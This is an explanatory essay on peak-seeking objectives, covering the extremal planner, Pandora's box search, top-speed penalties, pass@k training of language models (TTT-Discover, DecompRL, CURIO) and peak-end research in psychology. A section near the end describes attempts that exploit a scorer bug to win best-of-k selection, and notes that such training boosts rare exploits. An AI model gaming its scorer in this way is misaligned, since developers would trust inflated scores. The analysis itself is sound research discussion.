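Some researchers want a formula for how people actually plan, which needn't be a good way to plan. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Their *extremal planner* represents someone who cares about the most intense moment of an experience and neglects how long it lasted:

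V(s) = max over a of E[ max{ r, (1 − α)r + αV(s′) } ].

The inner maximum equals r + α·max(0, V(s′) − r). The planner values a step at its immediate reward plus a fraction α of any amount by which the value of the next state exceeds that reward. At α = 0, the planner is greedy and counts only the immediate reward. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches the nested recursion.

No later leg of the level route improves on the first, so the route is worth 4 at every α. The rising route is worth 3 + 2α and the spike 9α. The level route is worth the most until α reaches 4/9, and the spike is worth the most after that. The rising route overtakes the level route only at α = 1/2, where the spike is already worth 4.5. As α increases, the extremal planner therefore switches from the greedy choice to the route with the highest peak, and it never chooses the rising route, which has the highest sum.

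No value of α can fix this, because duration does not enter the formula. Ten steps at a viewpoint with a reward of 6 are worth 6, the same as one step. An α of 1/2 is therefore not halfway between a rational planner and a peak-seeker. Unlike most of the other biases in the paper, the extremal planner does not reduce to ordinary planning at any value of its parameter.

### Where it parts from discounted improvements

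The discounted sum of improvements, with α in place of γ, also gives the values 4, 3 + 2α and 9α. The two scores agree whenever rewards never decrease before reaching their maximum, but they differ on the sequence 5, 3, 6. With α = γ = 0.9, the discounted improvements sum to 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.81. The extremal planner works backwards, giving 6 for the last step, 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 for the middle one, and 5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 5.63 for the whole sequence.

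Writing both as weighted averages shows where the gap comes from:

- Discounted improvements: 0.1 × 5 + 0.09 × **5** + 0.81 × 6 = 5.81
- Extremal planner: 0.1 × 5 + 0.09 × **3** + 0.81 × 6 = 5.63

During the dip, the improvement score still counts the 5 already received, while the extremal planner counts the current 3. This difference matters more when the dip is deeper. On the sequence 5, −100, 9, discounted improvements give 8.24, while the extremal planner gives 5 because, in its calculation, the 9 doesn't offset the −100.

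An extremal planner with α below 1 accounts for losses along the way. Given a choice between rewards of −100 then 9 and rewards of 8 then 0, it chooses the first only if α is above 0.991. A pure peak-seeker would choose the first regardless of the loss.

### What it maximises when outcomes are uncertain

Chan and colleagues describe these simulated people as maximising the expected maximum reward as α approaches 1. This description is exact only in deterministic problems. The formula doesn't track the best reward so far, so it has the same error as the nested recursion. After a guaranteed reward of 6, a hiker using the formula chooses the forest at every α, although the ridge has the higher expected peak.

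Their own test problems involve chance. In the random ones, every action has two possible next states, and in the grid a move goes astray one time in five. The simulations use the formula itself rather than its description, so this doesn't invalidate them, but it means that their results about reward inference, which a later section covers, concern a planner that only approximates a peak-seeker.

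However, the formula exactly solves the problem in which the agent can stop at any time and keep its latest reward, but can't go back to an earlier one. After each reward, the agent chooses between keeping r and going on, and the nested recursion compares the values of these two options. A hiker who has to give up the 6 to continue is right to prefer the forest. At α = 1, the extremal planner matches the flat-hunter whose Monday flat is gone by Friday. With α below 1, it matches someone who collects a discounted average of the rewards and can freeze the current reward permanently at any time.

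Whether that is closer to how people plan than the true peak objective is an empirical question, and the formula alone can't settle it.

### Paying to search

Economists have studied one mix of peak and sum since the 1970s. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) considered a searcher facing several closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward independent of the others. The searcher pays a fee to open each box and keeps only the best reward found, so the objective is the expected peak minus the sum of the fees. Weitzman called this *Pandora's problem*.

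A direct solution has to keep track of the best prize so far and of which boxes are still closed. With 20 boxes, there are over a million possible sets of closed boxes. Weitzman's solution needs one number for each box, the *reservation value* z, which satisfies

fee = E[ max(X − z, 0) ].

Here X is the unknown prize, and the right-hand side is the average improvement from opening the box for a searcher who already has z. This is the same call-option term that makes a peak-seeker take risks. A searcher whose best prize so far equals z breaks even on average by paying to open the box.

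The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value, then the next highest, and to stop when the best prize so far is at least as high as every remaining reservation value. Two boxes with the forest's and the ridge's rewards make an example:

| Box | Prize | Mean | Fee | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 or 7 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 12 or 0 | 6 | 2 | **8** |

For box A, someone who has 7 would gain 2 half the time, an average of 1, which equals the fee. For box B, someone who has 8 would gain 4 half the time, an average of 2.

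Box A has a higher mean, a lower fee, a better worst case and a smaller spread, but under the rule the searcher still opens B first. If B holds 12, the searcher stops with 12 − 2 = 10. If B is empty, the searcher opens A and ends with 8 − 3 = 5 on average. Opening B first is worth 7.5, while opening A first is worth 7.25 even if the searcher chooses optimally afterwards.

Weitzman's paper has an example with the same surprising feature. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains that opening the riskier box first gives the searcher more information about what to do next. In the two-box example here, finding a 12 in box B saves the fee for A. Stopping at a 9 in A also saves B's fee, but it gives up the chance of a 12.

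The same survey credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a new interpretation of the rule almost forty years later. They cap each prize at its box's reservation value and ignore the fees. Box A then always gives 7, and box B gives 8 or 0. The larger capped prize averages (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5, which is the value of the best plan. This works because each fee equals the average excess of the prize over the cap, and a searcher who follows the rule always keeps a prize that exceeds its cap.

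Delay changes the index. The lecture slides *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) give a version in which the prize arrives later and counts only β times as much:

fee = β·E[ max(X − z, 0) ] − (1 − β)·z.

The last term is what a searcher who already has z loses by waiting. At β = 0.9, the reservation values fall to 6.20 for A and 6.18 for B, so the searcher should now open A first.

Weitzman's rule also assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that both the order and the stopping rule can change if the searcher may take a closed box and save the fee. In the example, taking A unopened is worth 8, more than the 7.5 from following Weitzman's rule.

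Chemists with a list of candidate molecules and a price for each test are close to Weitzman's setting, as long as one test result does little to predict another. Molecules from the same family tend to have similar properties, so the results are often not independent, and then the simple index is only a rule of thumb.

### Limiting a lander's top speed

In Weitzman's problem, the agent wants a high peak and pays costs that add up. Nägele and colleagues trained an agent with these roles reversed. A simulated lunar lander, pushed about by random wind, earns ordinary rewards for landing safely and pays small penalties for using its engines. A real spacecraft shouldn't get too fast at any moment, for instance because of frictional heating. They therefore maximised

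E[ sum of rewards − c × (highest speed during the flight) ],

where c sets how much the top speed matters. The software layer that handles other peak objectives handles this one too. It adds the highest speed so far to the state and charges the agent c times any increase in it.

For comparison, they trained agents on a purely cumulative objective with a penalty of c times the squared speed at every step. They tested several values of c for each method, with five training runs per value. The agents penalized for their top speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between total reward and maximum speed.

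The squared-speed penalty is a poor substitute for a penalty on top speed. A descent at speeds 3, 3, 3, 3 has a total penalty of 36, and one at speeds 1, 1, 5, 1 has a total of 28, so the cumulative agent chooses the descent with the higher top speed. The total also grows with every additional moment of slow, careful flight.

By design, the comparison favours the method that trained on the quantity being measured. But squaring the speeds is only one possible substitute for using their peak. If the speeds are cubed instead, the steadier descent has the lower penalty, 108 against 128. A penalty based on a higher power might have closed some of the gap without any extra memory, but the experiment didn't test one. Nägele and colleagues suggest similar objectives for robots that should limit the largest force on their joints or motors.

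### Choosing a family and checking its parameter

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how to combine rewards may take knowledge of the field or trial and error, but the task often narrows the choice. If costs and finds have prices in the same currency, the peak minus the costs has no free parameter to tune. If the user can keep k results, the objective is the top-k sum, and if the agent can't return to earlier finds, the nested recursion is the right equation. Power sums and log-mean-exp are harder to justify from a task. They are useful mainly because they change smoothly and, in deterministic problems with a fixed length, need no memory.

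Before training anything, a designer can work out the switch point on a small example and then see what moves it. These are the results for the hiker's routes:

| Family | Original switch | All rewards doubled | 10 added to every reward | Each route walked ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and peak (λ) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mean and peak (λ) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Power sum (p) | 1.53 | 1.53 | 3.08 | 1.53 |
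| Log-mean-exp (τ) | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Top-k sum (k) | Between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 2 | 18 |
| Extremal planner (α) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

It is therefore unsafe to copy a value of p between projects that measure reward from different zero points, or a value of τ between projects that use different units. The weight in a sum-and-peak mix needs rechecking when episodes get longer or when the two terms measure different things. In the lander, for example, changing from metres per second to kilometres per second would make the same c a thousand times weaker.

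After training, practitioners should log the total and the peak separately, because the mixed score can rise while the part that matters falls. Nägele and colleagues plot total reward against top speed for every value of c they tried. A plot like this lets someone pick an acceptable trade-off without choosing c in advance.

It can also reveal compromises that no weight would select. Suppose the hiker has a fourth route with rewards 6, 3 and 2, for a sum of 11 and a peak of 6. At every λ, either the rising route or the spike scores higher. But a hiker who sets a minimum requirement instead of a weight, by insisting on a peak of at least 6 and otherwise wanting the highest sum, would choose the fourth route.

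Over many walks, tossing a coin to choose between the rising route and the spike gives an average sum of 11 and an average peak of 7, which is better than the fourth route. This is a good reason to randomize in a program that runs thousands of times, but a weaker one for a person who will walk only once.

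## Seeking the best of many attempts with language models

Developers increasingly train language models with a version of the peak objective that scores a set of attempts at one problem by the best attempt. For example, a model writes eight programs for the same task, a checker tests them all, and only the best one counts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. *Max@k* is the expected highest reward among k independent attempts, and it equals pass@k when a correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.

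### When attempts form a trajectory

Independent attempts resemble a trajectory in which the problem resets after every step. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), Walder and Karkhanis credit a 2022 paper with proposing the expected maximum reward under such resets as a way to encourage exploration.

One thing is missing compared with the peak-seeker of earlier sections, which is that the model makes each attempt without knowing the best so far. The earlier agent that chose twice between a sure 6 and a coin flip for 10 or 0 could do one of each, for an expected peak of 8. A model making two independent attempts can only set the probability q of flipping, and its expected peak is

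6(1 − q)² + 16q(1 − q) + 7.5q² = 6 + 4q − 2.5q².

The best q is 0.8, which gives 7.6. So the best policy for two attempts is random, although the best policy for one attempt is always to take the 6.

Attempts form a full trajectory when each one starts from the result of an earlier one. The state is the current solution, the action is an edit, and the reward is the quality of the edited version. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe reusing a solution as adding a timestep to its trajectory.

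### Two policies, two problems

Suppose policy A always solves one problem and never solves another, while policy B solves each of them 40% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | **0.64** |
| 4 | 0.50 | **0.87** |
| 8 | 0.50 | **0.98** |

More attempts don't help A, because it always fails the second problem. For B, the chance of failing a given problem eight times in a row is 0.6⁸, or about 0.017.

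With right-or-wrong rewards, this conflict arises only when there is more than one problem. On a single problem, pass@k rises whenever the chance of success rises, so the same policy is best for every k. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle et al., 2026) makes this point and describes pass@k as a change in how much training effort each problem gets. With graded rewards, the number of attempts can change the best policy even on one problem, as in the choice between a 6 and a coin flip.

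### Why rare successes get more weight

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Raising p slightly raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times as much. Training for pass@k therefore multiplies the ordinary gradient for each problem by this factor. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) interprets the second part, (1 − p)^(k−1), as the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. A success matters only to the extent that the others would have failed.

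| Chance of success on one attempt | Weight at k = 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.0000008 |

Compared with ordinary training, problems that the model solves less than about a quarter of the time get more weight, and the rest get less. *RSPO* (2025), short for risk-seeking policy optimization, gives the example of a model that solves a problem half the time and has ten attempts. Its chance of failing all ten is below one in a thousand, so further training on that problem is redundant.

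For graded rewards, let r be the reward for one attempt and M the highest reward among the other k − 1. The attempt should get credit for how much it raises the group's maximum, which is max(r − M, 0). Exact planning credits improvement in the same way, but compares r with the best past reward instead of M. If a training program instead gives every attempt the group's maximum, a poor attempt gets credit for appearing beside a good one, a problem that *RSPO* calls "hitchhiking". Hitchhiking cancels out over enough samples, but it makes training noisy.

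Much of the 2025 work is about estimating these quantities well from a limited batch. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* averages the maximum reward over every group of k attempts in a larger batch. If four attempts earn 0, 3, 5 and 9, the six pairs have maximums of 3, 5, 9, 5, 9 and 9, so the estimate of max@2 is 6.67.

Putting the observed success rate into the pass@k formula is simpler but biased. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, it gives a pass@8 of 0.66, while averaging over all groups of eight attempts gives 0.77. *RSPO* derives both kinds of estimator. The simpler one is still useful because it works when k is larger than the batch.

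According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Yunhao Tang and colleagues (not the group behind recursive reward aggregation) first proposed training directly for pass@k, and Walder and Karkhanis extended this to graded rewards. The 2026 paper adds an estimator whose credits average to zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

### TTT-Discover

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method from January 2026, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem in order to find one excellent solution to it. The name is short for "test-time training to discover". Each of its 50 training steps works as follows:

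1. The program picks eight starting solutions from an archive.
2. The language model gpt-oss-120b makes 64 attempts from each, consisting of reasoning and code.
3. An evaluator scores all 512 results and gives invalid ones 0.
4. The archive takes in the best two results from each starting solution.
5. The program updates the model's weights once.

At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring solution it has found. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs around $500.

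The training objective is log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward for an attempt. Apart from a constant factor, it is the log-mean-exp of the previous section with β = 1/τ, applied to attempts instead of steps. A larger β brings it closer to the maximum. Training weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR).

When β was fixed, large values made early training unstable, while small values left almost no signal later, when improvements had become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group of 64 attempts, so that the weights always have a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ln 2 from equal weights. This standard measure of concentration equals ln 2 when half of the attempts share all the weight equally.

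Suppose three programs run in 2,000 microseconds and one in 1,900. If the reward is 2,000 divided by the runtime, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.053. With β = 2, the fastest program gets 27% of the weight, just above an equal share of 25%. With the adaptive rule it gets 81%, and it would still get 81% if the gap were ten times smaller.

To pick starting solutions, the program scores each archived solution by

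Q + c·D·P·√(1 + T)/(1 + n).

Q is the best reward from one edit of this solution, or the solution's own reward if the program hasn't edited it yet. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. n counts how often the program has built on this solution or its descendants, and T counts these expansions across all solutions. D is the range of rewards in the archive, and c sets how much to explore. Similar formulas in game-playing programs use the average result for Q, but this one uses the best because a discovery needs only one good descendant.

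A chain of edits is a trajectory, but TTT-Discover trains on each edit as if it were a separate one-step problem. An edit that lowers the score now but makes a breakthrough possible three edits later gets no reward for the breakthrough. The method might still build on such an edit, but only because the archive favors rarely tried solutions, and only if the edit ranks among the best two and is kept.

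### Results and what produced them

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried. For most of these problems, the table compares their result with the best earlier result and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same untrained model.

| Problem | Better if | Best earlier | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | **0.380876** |
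| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | **1.50287** |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | **0.9610** | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, in microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | **1,161** |
| Fishing-net programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | **567,062** |
| Scheduling programming contest | Higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | **848,414,228** |
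| Removing noise from blood-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | **0.71** |

The margins vary a lot. The contest wins are narrow, and the fishing-net run started from another AI system's program that would already have placed fifth. The kernel, a small program for graphics chips, is clearly faster than the best human entry. On an A100 chip it takes less than half the time (2,198 microseconds against 4,531), although training used no timings from that chip. TTT-Discover did not beat the top human entry in a second kernel competition, and it tied the best known result on a circle-packing problem.

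Independent attempts alone beat the earlier record on Erdős' problem, and a search method that never updates the model scored 0.70 on the blood-cell data. Training on the problem therefore can't fully explain these records.

An experiment on the H100 kernel separates the parts:

| Training | Starting solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β | Archive formula | **1,203** |
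| Fixed β = 2 | Archive formula | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Archive formula | 1,986 |
| None | Archive formula | 2,061 |
| Adaptive β | Usually the best, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Neither training objective improves much on independent sampling without reuse. With reuse, training for the average reward helps only slightly, while the peak-seeking objective cuts the runtime by about 40%. The objective therefore seems to matter much only when attempts build on each other. These results come from one task, with one reported run per row, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Jiang and colleagues, who developed the same objective for right-or-wrong problems, recommended the fixed β of 2 in a 2025 paper.

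### DecompRL's softer maximum

Decugis and colleagues use log-mean-exp for a different reason. Their model splits a programming task into at most six functions and writes eight versions of each. With six functions, the model writes a plan and 48 short pieces of code, which can be combined into 8⁶, or 262,144, complete programs. Training tests 512 of these programs.

With so many programs, a hard maximum gives almost no signal. The credit for an attempt is the group's score minus the score without that attempt, and if two programs succeed, removing either one leaves the maximum at 1. Log-mean-exp still gives both some credit. (Decugis and colleagues use β for the temperature τ, so a small β in their paper corresponds to a large one in TTT-Discover.) For 16 separate attempts and a temperature of 0.3, a successful attempt gets:

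| Successes out of 16 | Average | Hard maximum | Log-mean-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.297 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.134 |
| 8 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.019 |

At a suitable temperature, log-mean-exp is close to an average of pass@1, pass@10, pass@100 and pass@1000, so it favours hard problems without dropping the easier ones.

Decugis and colleagues compared their method with other ways of training Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, on 279 programming problems. GRPO is a standard method that trains for the average reward. The pass@8 column shows results for a method that Zhipeng Chen and colleagues published in 2025, and the next column shows results for log-mean-exp without splitting the task. Each entry is the share of problems solved within a budget of generated tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word.

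| Tokens per problem | GRPO | Pass@8 training | Log-mean-exp | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.15 | **0.19** | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | **0.29** | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | **0.32** | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | **0.40** |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | **0.44** |
| 500,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.48** |

As the theory predicts, Pass@8 training does worse with small token budgets and better with large ones, but it leads by only about six problems at 500,000 tokens. DecompRL leads GRPO by about eleven at that budget, and some of that lead comes from recombining functions rather than from the objective.

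### Adding curiosity

A strong preference for the best attempts can make a model abandon a direction before it leads to good results. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds an exploration bonus to TTT-Discover's objective. A small second network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. A token usually gets a bonus if this prediction is poor and the token wasn't the language model's most likely choice. The bonus shrinks during training.

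Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with the same system without the bonus, averaging three runs per setting. With Qwen3 models of three sizes, CURIO did better on five of six mathematical problems and tied on circle packing. The largest gain, from 0.785 to 0.928, was on a matrix problem with the biggest model. With the smallest model, the score on one set of noisy cell data rose from 0.647 to 0.717, although another method that trains on the test problem reached 0.721.

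Most of the other gains are small, and the main results don't include the spread between runs. On Erdős' problem, CURIO with the smallest model averaged 0.380932, against 0.380995 for the control. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported the same value as CURIO's for plain TTT-Discover with a model of the same family and size, so differences between runs or implementations could be as large as the gain. Feng and colleagues also chose the strength of the bonus for most tasks by testing it on those same tasks, which favours CURIO. The largest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks.

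### Weaker single attempts and more computing

Changing the weights on problems can make single attempts worse. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and an update changes these rates to 77% and 11%. Average pass@1 falls by 0.01, while average pass@8 rises by about 0.018. The gradients of the two objectives always agree for any one problem, but *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the objectives can conflict in this way when a model has to handle many problems.

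Decugis and colleagues report the opposite tradeoff for GRPO, which improved single attempts on another set of problems but lowered pass@k at large k. The table above doesn't show that loss at the budgets it covers. At 500,000 tokens, the model's solve rate was 0.39 before GRPO and 0.44 after.

The extra attempts also need computing power, and counting only tokens can miss some of it. To test 512 programs for one problem, DecompRL generates about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, which cuts generation time from 2,100 seconds to 42. But running the programs takes 11,878 seconds either way, so the total time falls by only 15% if nothing runs in parallel. With parallel hardware, the speedup was between 1.3 and 3.6 times.

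### When the scorer is wrong

Keeping the highest-scoring of many attempts also selects for errors in the score, for the reason given earlier. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose true quality and scoring error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the highest score then comes from error, but the true quality of the selected attempt still rises with the number of attempts.

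Now suppose that one attempt in a thousand also exploits a bug that gives it an enormous score, while its true quality is 0.

| Attempts | True quality of the winner without the bug | Chance that an exploit wins | True quality of the winner with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 25,600 | 2.9 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 |

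In *over-optimisation*, more attempts eventually make the result worse while the score keeps improving. Training for the best of k would make this start after fewer attempts, because it gives a rare exploit the same extra weight as a rare insight. At k = 8, an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts gets nearly eight times its ordinary weight.

Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem for molecules and proteins, where a predictor scores candidates in place of a more expensive laboratory test. They look for several high-scoring candidates that are at least a set distance apart. Similar candidates probably share a scoring error, so the candidates in a varied list are less likely to all fail.

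They also penalise policies that concentrate on too few candidates. This builds on a 2021 result by Derman and colleagues, which shows that maximising a score minus a suitable penalty is the same as maximising the worst case over a set of possible scoring errors. Spreading over too many candidates is also harmful. If a good protein could still grow by five amino acids, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to extend it fully, and a method that samples in proportion to reward may almost never stop at the good protein.

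TTT-Discover's tasks are unusually well protected against false high scores. Anyone can check a mathematical construction by calculation, and the contest programs were also run on private tests that were not used in training. For the kernels, Yuksekgonul and colleagues retimed the finalists three times on the target hardware before choosing one. Even so, the competition's organisers warned that the winning kernel's low-precision numbers, which the rules allow, could cause instability in full workloads. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal program similarly warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insight.

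### When the average is the right target

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct attempt. If an assistant answers only once, its success rate is pass@1, so policy A is better, at 0.50 against 0.40 for policy B. Policy B still scores 0.40 if it generates two answers and one is picked at random.

Policy B gives two correct answers 16% of the time and exactly one 48% of the time. If an imperfect checker picks the correct one with probability s in the second case, B's score is 0.16 + 0.48s, which exceeds policy A's 0.50 only if s is above about 0.71. A checker that good may be hard to find for open-ended advice, where nobody has a reliable test.

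The average is also the better target for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because it can't discard its bad attempts and keep only the best one.

A developer can use both objectives at different stages. Decugis and colleagues suggest using DecompRL to find correct solutions to hard problems, then training an ordinary model to produce those solutions in one attempt. They have not tested this pipeline. It would use the peak objective only for the search, where programs can check the results, and the average objective for the deployed model.

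## Whether people judge experiences by their peaks

So far the peak has been a goal that designers give to a program. In their work on the extremal planner, Chan and colleagues also use it to describe how people judge experiences. This idea comes from the *peak-end rule* in psychology, which holds that people remember an episode according to its most intense moment and its ending. The peak of a painful episode is therefore its worst moment. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that an episode's length has little influence on how people judge it afterwards.

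Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an early experiment by Varey and Kahneman. People read lists of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, which another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort to the same episode. The longer series has a higher sum (19 versus 15) but a lower average of peak and ending (6 versus 8). Across all the lists, peak and ending together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and duration added only 3%.

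### Cold water

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether the rule could lead people to choose more pain. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. Most still found the extra 30 seconds painful, but less so than the first 60. The order of the trials varied between students. Each student then chose which trial to repeat.

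The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points (on a 14-point scale) while the water warmed, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose it. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because for the second group the longer trial ended little or no better than the shorter one. In a replication without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the longer one.

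Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but duration hardly affected their choice. Their choice correlated at 0.80 with their comparison of overall discomfort and at only 0.16 with their comparison of durations.

This experiment is evidence about endings and duration, but it doesn't test whether peaks matter, because the worst moment was about equally bad in both trials.

### Colonoscopy

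The first evidence from real medical pain came from *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), in which Redelmeier and Kahneman compared the pain hospital patients reported during a procedure with the pain they remembered afterward. Remembered pain correlated strongly with pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, and patients didn't remember long procedures as particularly bad. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the colonoscopies in the study lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

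Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, followed this with a randomised trial of 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These extra minutes were uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. The patients didn't know which version they had.

| Measure | Standard ending | Extended ending |
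|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The drop in remembered discomfort is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, about a fifth of the standard deviation between patients. The average of worst and final pain falls by 0.45, from 5.3 to 4.85, close to the 0.5 drop in remembered discomfort. Average pain over the whole procedure falls by only 0.2. The two groups' results fit the peak-end rule better than a plain average, assuming the pain and discomfort scales are comparable.

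Across individual patients, however, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44), the final pain (0.33) or duration (0.10). A combination of worst and final pain might predict remembered discomfort better than either does alone.

The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors found. After this adjustment, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the extended ending (confidence interval 2% to 96%). Among the 426 patients who were otherwise unlikely to come back, 43% returned after the extended ending and 32% after the standard one.

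### Peaks against averages

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. Peak and ending together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so they account for about a third of the variation. The beginning, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability had weaker effects, and duration had essentially none. An earlier version, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), used 85 studies of peaks and 95 of endings and found a correlation of 0.57.

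But an experience's average predicted people's evaluations about as well as its peak and ending did. Experiences with higher peaks tend to have higher averages, so it is hard to tell from correlations whether people use the peak or the average. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, show that someone who compares experiences by peak and ending can prefer the ones that are better on average.

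There is strong evidence that people don't judge past experiences by adding up the moments, but weaker evidence that they give the peak more weight than other moments. A model that uses the mean would fit much of the same data, because the mean ignores duration just as the peak-end rule does. Ten minutes at a steady 6 have the same mean as one minute at a steady 6.

### Gifts, meals and holidays

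The evidence for pleasant experiences is more mixed. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford gave trick-or-treating children a chocolate bar, a piece of bubblegum or both. Children who got the chocolate and then the gum were less satisfied than those who got only the chocolate. Students were likewise less satisfied with a great DVD followed by an average one than with the great DVD alone.

In *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, Mah and Bernstein (2019) report that the 2008 effect was very large, at 1.35 standard deviations. They calculate that the candy experiment had only about a 55% chance of detecting even a large effect of 0.8. Effects found in small experiments tend to be overestimates, so Mah and Bernstein tested the idea again with 988 people across three experiments.

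In the first experiment, 560 children and adults received a Mars bar, a lollipop or both, and rated their satisfaction on a scale of seven faces. The Mars bar alone scored 5.72 and the lollipop alone 4.53. A Mars bar followed by a lollipop scored 5.76, but it would have scored about 5.1 if people averaged the peak and the ending.

A second experiment, with 203 students, also found no effect. In the third, 8- to 15-year-olds rated magnetic rocks 6.04 when they got only the rocks and 5.50 when a wooden craft stick followed. The groups had only 23 and 22 children, so the difference could be due to chance. Children who got the stick first and the rocks last gave a rating of 5.46, close to that of the children who got the stick last, although the peak-end rule predicts no drop for them. The data from all three experiments were about eight times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one.

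People rated the candy immediately and without eating it first, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people remember a long pleasant afternoon. Mah and Bernstein cite other studies that found little or no peak-end effect in memories of holidays and judgements of pleasant meals. But they also cite studies that found the effect for study sessions, music and imagined lives. In the study of imagined lives, people rated a happy life that ended early as more desirable than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less happy.

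It is also unclear what counts as the peak of a long episode. The peak of a holiday could be a minute at a waterfall or the whole of the best day. In a study of well-being reports, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether peaks and endings meant moments, days or weeks, and on how general the question was. Breaks between activities may also matter. In *On the Making of an Experience*, Ariely and Zauberman tested whether people combine the moments of an experience differently when it seems to have several parts.

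Kahneman and colleagues expected exceptions from the start. They thought duration might count when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected, and that a moment of hope might not count if the episode ends in disappointment. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, found that people neglect duration when they see an experience as numbers but not when they see it as a graph. The experiment with 2, 5, 8 and 4 used lists of numbers, which is a reason for caution about its results.

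### Remembering, choosing again and acting

Someone may remember a walk by its best view without choosing that walk again or heading for the best view at every junction. That peaks shape memory, that they shape later choices, and that people seek them at each step are therefore separate claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

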